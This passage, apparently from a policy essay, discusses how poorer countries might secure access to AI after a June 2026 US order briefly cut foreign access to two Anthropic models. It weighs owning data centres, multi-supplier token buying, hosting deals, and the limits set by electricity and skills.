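The best argument for countries owning their AI is what happened in June 2026. On 12 June, the American government barred everyone who was not a US national from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of the offer. According to The Crossbill's *US orders Anthropic to block Indians, other foreign nationals*,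 the Indian investor Aakrit Vaish said that the episode "completely changes things" for India's plans to build its own AI.

A software exporter that loses its main tool for 18 days could miss deadlines and lose clients. A national data centre would have let developers switch to an open-weight model, but it would not have restored access to Fable 5. Developers could also have run an open-weight model on rented machines in another country, as long as the cloud company was not subject to the same order.

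A country that owns a data centre also depends on the United States for the next generation of chips. Under a rule announced on 16 November 2026, American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chips already installed keep working, so owning them protects a country better against a sudden cut-off than against a long one.

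Some want to go further and build frontier models outside the United States and China. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could do this by pooling their compute, talent and data. It puts the shares of global AI compute at about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. Leicht doubts that this approach would work for mid-sized economies today. He suggests that they instead host American data centres and offer cheap energy in return for a contract that guarantees access to frontier models. If the company broke the contract, its data centre would lose power.

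That bargain gives the host country some leverage over the company but less over the American government, which issued the order in June. Leicht expects American companies with billions invested abroad to lobby against such orders. The plan also requires surplus electricity and a secure site, which rules out many of the poorest countries.

For most poor countries, the cheapest protection is probably to buy tokens from more than one supplier, keep copies of good open-weight models, and arrange in advance to rent machines that can run them. A small local cluster could be part of this. With 400 chips, as in the South African project, a country could run 50 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy, or one copy for every 2,000 developers in the example. That might be enough for developers to ask questions during an outage, but not to run agents all day.

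### What free tokens cannot fix

Many people could not use AI even if a donor paid for every token. Roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and many low-income households cannot afford mobile data. Brookings reports that only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 across 15 African countries have basic computer skills, and that the continent will need 23 million more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics by 2030.

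Local data centres can make the electricity problem worse before they help. Data centres use about 20% of Ireland's electricity. In a small country with a weak grid, a 100-megawatt centre running day and night would take a large part of the supply, and the government would have to choose between supplying the centre and supplying homes or factories. New power stations that a data centre pays for could eventually serve other customers, but that takes years.

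The World Bank recommends that low- and middle-income countries invest in connectivity, compute, locally relevant data and skills together, and calls this a "largely no-regret approach". This claim is more convincing for connectivity and skills than for chips. Fibre cables and trained engineers are useful whichever company sells the best model, and whether a country buys tokens or runs models on its own machines. Chips lose much of their value within about five years, though countries can also lose engineers to emigration.
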